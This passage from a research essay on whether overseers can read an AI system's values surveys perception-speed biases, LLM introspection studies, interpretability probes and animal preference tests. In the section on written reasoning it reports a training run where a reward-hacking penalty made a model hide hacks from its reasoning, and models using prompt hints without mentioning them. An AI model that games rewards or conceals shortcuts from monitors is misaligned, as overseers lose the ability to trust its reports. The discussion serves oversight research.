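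A replay also doesn't help someone who can see what happened but can't judge it. Software can check a formal mathematical proof for a reader who doesn't understand it, but no such checker exists for most of what people want from an AI system.

### Humans who serve ants

An overseer faces a related difficulty when giving a system its goals rather than reading them, because the instructions can only mention things the overseer can think of. Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a thought experiment about superintelligent AI. People can't give examples of options that no person could imagine, so Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow made humans serve them. Seven short "memoirs" by these humans describe different ways this might go.

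In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, both of which an ant could want. Then a disease kills many ants. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant could have asked them to, and the colonies collapse.

In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony and are free to act as they like. They set up huge anteater farms, release the animals beside colonies and spear them, usually in time. The ants have no concept of a farm. An ant sees only that an anteater appears and a human kills it, which is also what it would see if the humans were simply protecting the colony. More anteaters would turn up than before, but the ants could not connect this with the humans. In the terms used above, the farms are in h but not in f(h).

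The ants could set tighter rules for the humans. Humans who may only pass on information can tell the ants where food and predators are, but can't explain infection. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but can't use an antifungal treatment. These rules prevent some disasters but also rule out much of the help the humans could have provided.

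In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the humans' question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the offer would be a very different creature.

The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen with AI. Conitzer assumes that each arrangement is possible, and acknowledges that the comparison fails in places, because humans and ants both evolved but people design AI systems. The story also concerns machines as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. The gap is much narrower for present systems, and an overseer can usually ask for an explanation and follow it.

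The comparison may also understate human abilities, since ants can't build instruments, write down theories or teach each other physics. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language, culture and help from AI could let people keep understanding more, but sees no grounds for confidence that they will be able to understand everything important. Conitzer gives the example of quantum physics, which still strains human intuition after a century. The grandmasters who learned some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas offer a little reason for hope, although they were studying a game that people had invented.

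## How the speed of an action changes what people read into it

An overseer with a complete record of what an AI system did still has to interpret it. Psychologists have found that an action's speed can change how much thought and intention people see in it, even when everything else about the action stays the same.

### More mind at human speed

Timescale bias is a tendency to see more mind in things that move at about the speed of a person. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, tested for it in four studies. In the first, 240 people rated how fast 22 things move and how much they seem to have a mind, including rocks, sunflowers, sloths, dogs and hummingbirds. The further something was from human speed, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in three groups of raters. Among the animals, a curve that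 rose and then fell with speed explained 37% of the differences in mind ratings, while a straight line explained only 6% and brain weight predicted very little.

People may credit dogs with minds for many reasons besides their speed, so the other three studies changed only the speed, as far as possible. Viewers rated qualities such as intelligence, consciousness and intention. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in ratings that speed explained. Where the same people rated several films, this share is calculated after allowing for differences between viewers.

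| What people watched | Viewers | How the speed varied | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, toy figures and an animation | 63 | Films ran at human pace, at less than half of it, or at 2.5 to 8 times | 15% |
| Pedestrians | 49 | Walkers moved at about 0.5–0.7, 1.4 or 2.0–2.2 metres a second | 26% |
| An animated purple blob | 94 | The people around the blob moved faster than it, at the same speed or more slowly | 4% |

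In all three experiments, viewers saw the most mind at human speed. In one, a blob oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle at the same speed in every version, and only the people in the background sped up or slowed down. This is the best controlled of the experiments, because nothing about the blob changed, but it gave the weakest result, right at the usual limit of statistical significance.

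In these studies, viewers saw the least mind in the fastest robots and toys, perhaps because they looked automatic, but they saw the least in the slowest pedestrians. Morewedge and colleagues suspect that this difference depends on which speeds they happened to choose.

They also suggest that such a bias might exist because there is little point in guessing the thoughts of something too fast to escape or too slow to matter. A sunflower turns towards the light so slowly that few people would say it wants to, but in a time-lapse film it might well look as if it wants to.

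### Suspicion of fast and slow walkers

The qualities in those ratings are all good ones, so viewers might have liked the normal walkers better and rated them higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) tested this in *Timescale Halo* by asking 96 students to rate the pedestrians in the original films on eight good traits, such as "clever" and "loyal", and eight bad ones, such as "deceptive" and "irritable". Preston also worked on the first study.

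| Average rating out of 7 | Slow walker | Normal walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good traits | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Bad traits | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| "Scheming" alone | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |

People rated someone who walks at a normal speed as less capable of scheming. Scheming takes a good deal of thought, so if people simply saw more mind in that person, they should have rated the person as more capable of it.

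Liking explains only part of the pattern, though. Viewers' general feeling about a walker accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and bad traits, but only 22% of the link with good ones. Some of the ratings may also be sensible guesses. Fast walkers scored only 3.02 for patience, and people who hurry are often impatient. Hernandez and colleagues used only human walkers, so the halo may not explain why people see less mind in a fast robot.

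The effect may also need quite extreme speeds. In *Attributing Mind to Others*, an undergraduate thesis at Union College, Zhuzha (2011) filmed people walking at 3.9, 4.7 and 5.7 kilometres an hour, all within the normal range. In the original study, the fast walkers moved at more than 7 kilometres an hour and the slow ones at less than 2.5. At Zhuzha's speeds, average mind ratings were 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7, so speed made no detectable difference, although viewers could generally tell which walkers were faster.

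The study split only 64 students among three speeds, so it could have missed a modest effect. Zhuzha also removed the other pedestrians from the films, which could by itself have weakened the effect if viewers judge speed by comparison with the people nearby, as they seemed to with the blob.

The extreme speeds are the relevant ones for AI systems, because an agent that edits forty files in a minute is much further from a human pace than a brisk walker is. It is hard to predict from these experiments alone whether an onlooker would see the agent as a mindless process, like the sped-up robots, or as up to something, like the fast walkers. People's sense of a normal speed may also shift as they get used to working with such agents.

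### A shooting in slow motion

In 2007, a man shot and killed a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop. His lawyer argued on appeal that repeated slow-motion replays had made a reflex look intentional to the jury. The appeal court rejected the argument, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016).

*Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) tested the lawyer's idea in four experiments with 1,610 people. The experiments used real surveillance footage of a killing during an attempted robbery, and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion saw the action as more intentional than those who watched at regular speed.

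The researchers then simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people, drawn from viewers of each version of the shooting. At regular speed, 39 juries were unanimous from the start that the man had shot with intent to kill, compared with 150 in slow motion.

The difference between individual viewers was probably much smaller than this suggests, because a unanimous jury needs 12 people to agree. If each juror decides independently, the chance of a unanimous jury is the chance that one juror says yes, multiplied by itself 12 times:

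0.763¹² ≈ 0.039

0.854¹² ≈ 0.150

A rise from about 76% to 85% of viewers would therefore produce nearly four times as many unanimous juries. A small bias in each reader of a record can matter a great deal when a decision must be unanimous, but it would matter less if an overseer took a majority vote.

Slow motion seems to work partly by making viewers feel that the person had longer to think. On a scale from 0 to 100, viewers put the time the shooter had to assess the situation at 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion, as Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* reports. To correct for this, a viewer has to work out how long the action really took. *Time and video speed perception* (2025) gives the rule:

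original duration = length of the clip × playback speed

A 12-second clip at quarter speed shows 3 seconds of action. It is unclear whether people do anything like this sum in their heads.

Caruso and colleagues told viewers how much time had really passed, which weakened the bias but didn't remove it. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, they showed viewers both speeds, which also reduced the bias without eliminating it.

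Telling people how much a video has been slowed may work better for part of the problem. Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2022), in *Slow motion bias*, note that people who know this seem to stop overestimating how long an action took. But knowing the correct duration doesn't necessarily stop them from seeing too much intent, as the experiments with the shooting showed.

Viewers may also need to be told about small changes in speed. In *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match* (de'Sperati and Baud Bovy, 2017), none of 100 viewers noticed without prompting that a football match had been sped up or slowed down by up to 12%.

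### What happened when referees watched

Football referees are experts at judging fouls and now often use slow-motion replays, so studying them is a good way to test whether expertise protects people from the bias. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) asked 88 elite referees from five countries to judge 60 tackles from real matches. Each referee saw half the tackles at regular speed and half at quarter speed.

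The referees gave harsher penalties when they watched tackles in slow motion. In the statistical model that fitted best, slowing a clip multiplied the odds of a more severe decision, such as a red card instead of a yellow, by about 2.5. Slow motion didn't make the referees more accurate, since they agreed with an expert panel 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% at regular speed. The study recorded penalties, not judgements of intent, so the referees may have been reacting to how violent the tackles looked.

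Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, asked about intent directly and got a different result. Eighty elite English officials judged 60 incidents. They called 53.8% of them deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at regular speed, a difference small enough to be chance. But in slow motion they judged offences that had earned a yellow card on the pitch as less severe, and offences that had earned a red card as more severe, which made the two kinds easier to tell apart. The order in which they saw the two speeds made little difference.

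Mather and Breivik point out that the earlier football experiment used a single clip of one illegal tackle, and that its viewers were members of the public recruited online. Their own study used 60 incidents and expert viewers, and found no general bias towards intent. But every clip lasted six seconds, so the slow ones showed only a second and a half of play, centred on the contact, while the regular ones also showed the build-up and the aftermath. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds, so their slow clips lasted four times as long and gave referees more time to look. Neither study completely separates playback speed from what viewers had time to see.

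I think slow motion can make an action look more deliberate, especially to people without training, but it doesn't always. The evidence that it improves accuracy on hard judgements is poor. Spitz and colleagues recommend slow motion for questions of fact, such as whether there was contact, and regular speed for judging intent. Football's rule-makers gave similar advice, which Mather and Breivik think could be relaxed.

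### Judging an agent from its log

None of these experiments used a software agent or a transcript of its work. The closest ones used robots, and even newer robot studies often vary something other than speed. In *Mind Perception at Play* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024), 160 people watched a human actor and a humanoid robot perform the same gestures live, such as waving and drinking. They took longer to judge the robot's capacity to act than the human's, but rated both high about as often. The study compared kinds of action, so it doesn't show how people would have judged a much faster robot.

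The experiments also measured how much mind or intent people saw in an action, not what they thought its goal was. They therefore support only part of the argument's third premise. They show that an observer's interpretation can change when the behaviour doesn't, but not that observers assume human goals when the actual goal is unclear.

Applying the slow-motion results to AI oversight requires a further assumption, because a text log has no playback speed. Overseers read it at their own pace, which can be far slower than the agent's. Suppose an agent runs a hundred commands in two minutes and an overseer spends an hour reading them. If the overseer feels that the agent had an hour to notice its mistake, the log has had the same effect as slow-motion video. This seems plausible, but the video studies don't test it. A reader doesn't see the agent move, and the sense of extra time may depend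 on watching a body in motion.

A football referee can check a slow-motion replay by watching the tackle again at regular speed, but this wouldn't work for someone overseeing an AI. Nobody could follow a hundred commands in two minutes, so the overseer has to slow the record down to read it.

A person like the man in the doughnut shop can think only so much in a few seconds, so the extra time that viewers sense in slow motion is an illusion. An agent can do much more thinking in the same time. Suppose an agent that writes 100 tokens a second is warned that a folder is still in use, and deletes it five seconds later. In a person, that would look like carelessness or a reflex. But the agent could have written 500 tokens in between, or about 375 words, which is plenty to consider the warning and decide to ignore it.

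Caruso and colleagues told their viewers how long the shooting took, but telling the overseer that only five seconds passed could therefore cause the opposite mistake and make a considered choice look like an accident. The number of tokens between the warning and the deletion would better indicate how much the agent could have deliberated, although all 500 tokens might have been about something else.

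## What an AI's own words and internal states can show

Unlike a tick, a language model can answer questions in English about what it wants. This may be the strongest objection to the argument that differences in perception and speed could make AI values hard to read. An overseer who doesn't know whether a coding agent wants working programs or success messages can ask which it would choose if it could have only one. Such questions can cover situations that would be expensive or dangerous to set up. If the answers are reliable, it hardly matters that the agent reads tokens and works much faster than a person.

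A model's answer is evidence about its internal state only if the model detects the state, has words that fit it, and is disposed to report it. Doctors rely on the same three conditions when they question patients. A patient with nerve damage may not feel a burn, a small child may feel a pain but have no word for it, and a footballer in pain may tell the doctor that everything is fine in order to stay on the pitch. For a model, detection means only that a different state would have led to a different answer, and it doesn't require the model to feel anything.

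### Asking a model how long it took

Time is a good test case because researchers can check a model's estimates against a clock. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks, asked each model beforehand how long it would need, then timed it. The tasks included writing short programs, summarising documents and solving puzzles.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation between estimates and actual times |
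|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | None detectable |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | None detectable |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave time estimates that would suit a person, often tens of seconds or minutes for work that took them a few seconds. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as sample answers. But Garikaparthi also asked the models after they had finished, without sample answers, and they were still wrong. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. In a longer job with tools, GPT-5 reorganised some old code in 67 seconds and then estimated that it had taken about half an hour. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake on some of these jobs, estimating 30 seconds for runs that lasted ten minutes.

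Another experiment suggests that GPT-5 based its time estimates on how hard tasks sounded. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that sounded harder was quicker, and GPT-5 identified the slower task in only 2 of them. For example, a standard beginner's programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which sounds trivial, took 20.3. The test was small and noisy, with four of the pairs differing by less than a second. GPT-5's overestimates also shrank when Garikaparthi set it to reason for longer, from a median of 7.8 times at the lowest setting to 3.8 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the work taking longer, which brought it closer to the human durations that GPT-5 was guessing. The newer agents in AgentTime still mostly overestimated tasks they hadn't started.

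The models in these experiments failed to detect how much time had passed, although they had the words to describe it and nothing suggests that they were unwilling to answer. Their vocabulary makes this failure easy to overlook, because a person who says that a job took a minute has usually experienced that minute. GPT-5 apparently relied on what people have written about how long such jobs take them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue more generally that human-like answers from language models hide a different process, in which plausible wording replaces checking. They don't measure this, but Garikaparthi's results are a measured example of what they describe.

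### Detecting changes inside the model

Elapsed time is especially hard for a model to report, because it depends on hardware that leaves no trace in the text. Reports about a model's goals are more promising, since whatever produces the goals is at least partly inside the model. Researchers call the ability to report on one's own internal states introspection. They can test a model for it by changing an internal state and checking whether the report changes too, which would be very hard to do with animals.

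*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. In one example, Lindsey recorded the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.1 as it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on a control text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model replied that it did, and that the thought had to do with loudness or shouting. It replied before the added activity could have affected anything it had written, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own words.

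Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected concepts at the best place and strength. Even a successful answer can contain details that nobody can check. In the example with capital letters, the model also described the injected thought as "overly intense", a detail Lindsey warns may be an embellishment.

In a second experiment, on intentions, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it didn't belong, and the model afterwards called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from just before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of what it had meant to say therefore depended on its internal state, which is encouraging. But the second account was false, because Lindsey had written the word.

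Detecting a state doesn't guarantee that a model can name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open-weight models. The models often detected that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". An overseer could not tell from the answer "apple" alone whether it was a report or a guess. People chose the concepts in these experiments, so a suitable word always existed. A state that matches no human concept would presumably be harder to report.

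Models can also misidentify the cause of an unusual state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its internal activity. Two open-weight models that had passed the original test often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may have been detecting that something was odd without detecting that anyone had altered their internal activity.

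This problem is less serious for oversight than for a theory of introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as such, whereas an alarm can be useful without representing anything about itself. But an overseer who wants to know whether a strange goal came from the user's instructions or from training would need the model to identify the cause correctly.

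### Reports that an outsider could have made

A correct self-report is more informative if an outside observer couldn't have given the same answer from the visible text. Philosophers call such special knowledge of one's own mind privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which models reported their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens. Models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, largely regardless of the actual setting. Another model could infer the temperature from the same text just as accurately.

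Singh and colleagues found a similar problem when they had models predict labels computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well from representations of the individual words, before the model had combined them in context. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

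Other results are harder to explain by what an outside observer could know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and that it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In a study of grammar by Song and colleagues, however, models' stated judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. If Binder's result extends to goals, an overseer could learn something by asking an agent what it would do that they wouldn't learn by watching it.

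The most relevant success may be an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues describe. The researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Such weights are close to what this report means by values. The models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them, but an overseer could use the answers either way. The experiment is weaker evidence that models can report unfamiliar goals, because the researchers had defined the features.

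Developers may be able to train models to report states that they can't report at first. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) studied models that send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Models can't observe this routing in ordinary training. After special training, they could often name the expert that a layer had ranked highest for a given word, even in models with 256 experts per layer, where a random guess would be right 1 time in 256. When two experts were so nearly tied that rounding errors decided their order, the models usually named one of the two but could only guess which ranked first.

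Geiping could train this ability because software can look up which expert the model ranked highest. Nobody can look up a model's goals, so developers don't know which answers about them to reward. Even when correct answers are available, rewarding them may not be enough. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training taught models to answer without using the internal state they were supposed to report. Changing that state during training reduced the problem, because answers that didn't depend on it would then be wrong.

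### How training changes what models report

Post-training can make a model deny something it has detected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse certain requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts or internal states. When they removed the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, the model's detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Someone who believed the original model's denials would have greatly underestimated what it could detect.

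However, a model's reports aren't more reliable without post-training. The version of Gemma with only pre-training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another family of models, the ability to tell the difference appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. So post-training seems to have both produced the ability and partly suppressed it.

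Post-training may also change how models describe the world. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compares eight models' answers to an 18-item psychological questionnaire with existing answers from 5,171 adults. The questionnaire measures how far respondents see the world as good, safe, worth exploring and alive, where "alive" means animate and purposeful rather than mechanical. The models' average was below the human average on all four scales. The pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, but the post-trained version scored below that range on all three.

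Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in many kinds of request may come to represent the world as less safe. But the model may only have learned to answer questions like those in the questionnaire more cautiously, and the results fit both explanations. The pre-trained model's answers may not reflect its real view either, since it learned to continue text that people wrote and would tend to answer as they do. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the human sample was mostly American and chose to take part.

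The answers also depended on what came before the questions. When each of six models first held a 60-message conversation with a copy of itself, the average scores rose on all four scales. An overseer who gave a model the same questionnaire before and after a long conversation might therefore describe its outlook differently each time.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers often read it for signs of what a model is trying to do. But this reasoning can leave out things that affected the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the correct answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

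Penalising what a model writes can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting the reward through a shortcut the developers didn't intend) also affected the model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

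Anyone who read only the reasoning would probably have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was one small run and not part of any released model. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning would have caught most of them.

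### Finding and labelling patterns of activity

Developers can avoid relying on a model's willingness to report by examining its internal activity directly. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, often look for a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many units that can be stronger or weaker. Lindsey's pattern for capital letters is one example. The basic method is:

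direction = activity on examples with a property − activity on examples without it

Researchers can then measure how strongly the pattern appears when the model processes new text, or add it to the model's activity and see how the output changes.

Another method doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. They train a second network to break the model's activity down into thousands of features, each of which responds to some kind of input. They then look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a short label for what those passages have in common.

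A label of this kind can be too narrow, just as "blood" is too narrow a description of what a tick will drink. Suppose a feature in a language model is active in 1,000 passages, of which 200 contain apologies. If a researcher reads only the 20 passages in which the feature is most active, and all 20 contain apologies, the researcher will probably label it "apology". That label would fit every passage the researcher read but not the other 800. If those 800 share a pattern for which people have no word, reading more of them might not help the researcher find a better label.

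Researchers can check a feature's label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, but they still have to choose the text. They can also change the feature and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* contains a test of the second kind. The researchers found the direction that separated, on average, the concepts Gemma usually detected from those it usually missed. One end of this direction was associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous", so they suggested that it captured something like confidence.

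They then took concepts that Gemma usually detected and replaced only their values along this direction with values from concepts it usually missed. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they instead kept the original values along this direction and replaced everything else, detection fell to 44.4%. The direction mattered, but explaining detection by "confidence" alone would have left out about as much as it covered.

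The method can also produce a direction that means very little. Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on a set of sentences about right and wrong actions, trained a classifier on a model's internal activity, and still got a direction. A researcher therefore needs more evidence than the existence of a direction before giving it a name such as "moral judgement".

Geiping makes a related point about such classifiers, or probes, which are themselves interpretations fitted to data. If a probe is used to identify which expert a model used, researchers can check its output against the routing. They have no such record of whether the model regards an action as good or bad, so they can only compare the probe's output with the model's behaviour, its answers or other probes.

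Even so, internal evidence can correct a mistaken reading of what a model says. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers traced Gemma's denials to features that they called gates, which produce the answer "No" by default. Other features respond to injected concepts and suppress the gates, so a "No" can mean that this signal was too weak to overcome the default rather than that there was no signal at all. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found a signal that was hidden in ordinary use. Researchers injected one of nine concepts earlier in a conversation, removed it, and later asked the model about it. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes about 3.17 bits of information:

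log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17

The researchers recovered up to 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum. Datta and colleagues' letter-counting experiment is a simpler case. Using probes, they found the correct count inside models that gave the wrong answer.

These corrections concern what a model had detected or computed. Mistakes about its goals are harder to correct, because researchers who build a direction from examples have to know what to contrast. For the coding agent, they could compare its activity when a success message appears with its activity when a program works but prints no message. They couldn't assemble such examples for a goal nobody had thought of.

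Breaking an AI's internal activity down into features can reveal an unfamiliar feature before anyone has a word for it. People don't always need a word, since grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken an unlabelled feature and see whether the agent starts to choose different outcomes.

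## How researchers find out what animals want

Ruth Harrison attacked factory farming in her book *Animal Machines* (1964). The British government then convened a committee on the welfare of intensively farmed animals, led by the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell, according to *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals*. The committee's *Report of the Technical Committee to Enquire into the Welfare of Animals* (1965) objected to chicken wire, a thin netting with hexagonal holes, as a floor for caged hens. The committee thought hens' feet couldn't grip the wire well and recommended a heavier rectangular mesh.

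In 1973, Hughes and Black tested which floors hens prefer by putting a different floor in each half of a cage and recording where the birds spent their time. The hens preferred chicken wire overall, according to Fraser and Matthews (1997) in *Preference and Motivation Testing*.

The hens had no strong preference for any of the floors, so their choices don't prove that the committee recommended the wrong wire, though it may have. Later experiments found that hens prefer litter, such as wood shavings, to bare wire, and that they will learn to peck a key to reach it.

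The idea of asking animals what they want came from the committee's report. In an appendix, the ethologist W. H. Thorpe described African buffalo that had been captured in Kenya, kept in pens and then released in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall they came back and tried to get into the pens. Thorpe thought the buffalo could fairly judge between life in the pens and life in the park because they had tried both. But they had just arrived in a strange place that smelled of lions, so they may have wanted whatever was familiar.

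### Letting animals choose

In the simplest preference test, researchers give an animal two or more options and record which it takes, or how long it spends with each. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, first gave hens free access to a battery cage and a larger pen for 12 hours, and found no preference. She then used a T-shaped maze, where the direction a hen turned determined whether it spent the next five minutes in a battery cage or an outdoor run. The hens tended to choose the run.

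The first result could mean that hens don't care about space, or, as Dawkins suggests in a passage that the Animal Welfare Institute quotes, that the hens didn't regard the pen as different enough from the cage. Both were indoors, and the pen differed mainly in its size and the wood shavings on its floor. Those differences are obvious to a person, but a choice test can't distinguish an animal that doesn't care about a difference from one that hasn't noticed it.

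Familiarity affected the second result. Hens from cages tended to choose the cage at first, but switched to the run after spending a few minutes in it. Preferences can take much longer to change. Fraser and Matthews describe sows that strongly preferred the concrete floors they knew to metal and plastic ones, and lost much of this preference only after several weeks of living with all three.

The design of the apparatus can also determine the result. In one experiment, sows about to give birth mostly used the narrowest of three stalls, and in another they strongly preferred the widest. The first set of stalls had solid sides and open ends, so a narrow stall hid the sow better and she could walk straight through it. In the second set, she had to back out. Either difference, rather than a preference about width, could explain the contradictory results.

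What an animal wants can depend on its circumstances, so a simple question about its preferences may not have one answer. Tests of whether pigs prefer straw to bare concrete gave inconsistent results. Further work showed that pigs like straw for foraging but hardly care about it while using a feeder, and that they lie on it when the room is cool and avoid it when the room is warm. Sows want it much more just before giving birth, when they would naturally build a nest.

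An animal may also choose something that is bad for it. Hens keep using "trap-nests", which hold them without food or water for hours after they lay, but a hen entering one is probably acting on her urge to lay, not on what happens next. Many fish swim away from water polluted with copper, but they generally fail to avoid phenol or selenium even at deadly levels, presumably because they can't detect them. Mayflies in a choice test would likewise prefer asphalt to a creek.

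### Making animals pay

Free choice gives the order of an animal's preferences but not their strength. A person may prefer grapes to cherries, and a house to a dungeon, and only one of those preferences matters much. Dawkins therefore borrowed the idea of demand from economics. The researcher makes the animal work for something, raises the price, and sees how much the animal goes on buying. The usual measure is elasticity:

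elasticity = change in log(amount bought) ÷ change in log(price)

Suppose a mink visits a compartment 20 times a day, and the researcher doubles the weight of the door. If its visits fall to 18, the elasticity is log(18 ÷ 20) ÷ log(2), or about −0.15. If they fall to 5, it is −2. Economists would call what the compartment offers a necessity in the first case and a luxury in the second. When researchers raised the number of times pigs had to press a plate for food from 1 to 30, the pigs pressed more and got about as much food as before, so food was a necessity for them. They didn't press enough to keep up their contact with another pig when that took more presses.

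Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, ran the best-known test of this kind. Each of 16 farm-bred mink lived in an ordinary cage with weighted doors to other compartments, which held a pool of water, a second nest, a raised platform, toys and so on. A European Food Safety Authority review from 2025, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, gives the heaviest doors that the mink would push on average: 2.06 kilograms for food, 2.00 for the pool, and about 1.3 for toys or a tunnel. (The researchers' manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, lists weights only up to 1.25 kilograms, so the exact prices are uncertain, but the pool came out as the most valued of the extra resources in both.)

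Mason and colleagues then shut the mink out of some compartments for a day and measured cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% when the mink lost access to food and by 34% when they lost the pool, but did not rise when they lost the second nest or an empty compartment. Cortisol also rises with activity, and the mink that became most active without the pool had the largest increases, so the increase is only modest evidence that the mink were frustrated.

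Timing the mink would have made water seem unimportant to them. In another study in the European review, young mink with a pool spent about nine minutes a day in it or at its edge. Time is also a poor measure of how much cows want pasture. Across several studies, they spent between 8% and 72% of their available time there, according to *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior*. *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed* (von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues, 2017) reports a test in which 22 cows had to push a weighted gate to reach pasture or fresh feed. They pushed 31 kilograms on average for pasture and 37 for feed, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had expected the weight for feed to be close to the most a cow could push. If it was, the test couldn't have shown a cow wanting pasture more than feed.

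Tests that make animals work for what they want can mislead in other ways. Mink made fewer visits when the doors were heavier but stayed longer each time, so counting only their visits would understate how much they still wanted to get in. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* avoids this by giving mice exactly ten seconds of drinking each time they do the required work. The type of work also matters. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, found that hens put a low priority on litter compared with a larger cage. Their hens had to peck a key to move a wall. Hens naturally peck to get food but walk to reach a new place, so Fraser and Matthews doubt that pecking is a fair measure of how much they want room.

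In *What do animals want?*, Franks (2019) raises the deeper objection that these tests assume animals would rather avoid effort. Many animals will work for food even when they can get the same food without working, so some of them seem to value the work. A demand test also can't easily measure how much an animal wants to have choices, because even an animal that refuses to work has made a choice.

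Franks also points out that what an animal wants depends on how it lives. Rats in ordinary laboratory cages worked hard for opioids, but rats in large, social enclosures avoided them (though later attempts to repeat this had mixed results). Sugar water doesn't motivate pigs or horses in poor condition, although most researchers assume that any pig or horse will like it. An accurate measurement of what a caged animal wants may therefore reflect how the cage has affected it.

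### Setting one want against another

In a motivational trade-off, an animal can satisfy one want only by giving up something else it wants, such as food or safety, so researchers can compare the strength of the two wants. Dawkins offered hens a choice between a cage with litter for dust-bathing but no food and a wire-floored cage with food. As *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes, they normally chose the litter but switched to the food when they were hungry. Dawkins tested them after 0, 3 and 12 hours without food and estimated that they wanted to dust-bathe about as much as they wanted to eat after three hours without food.

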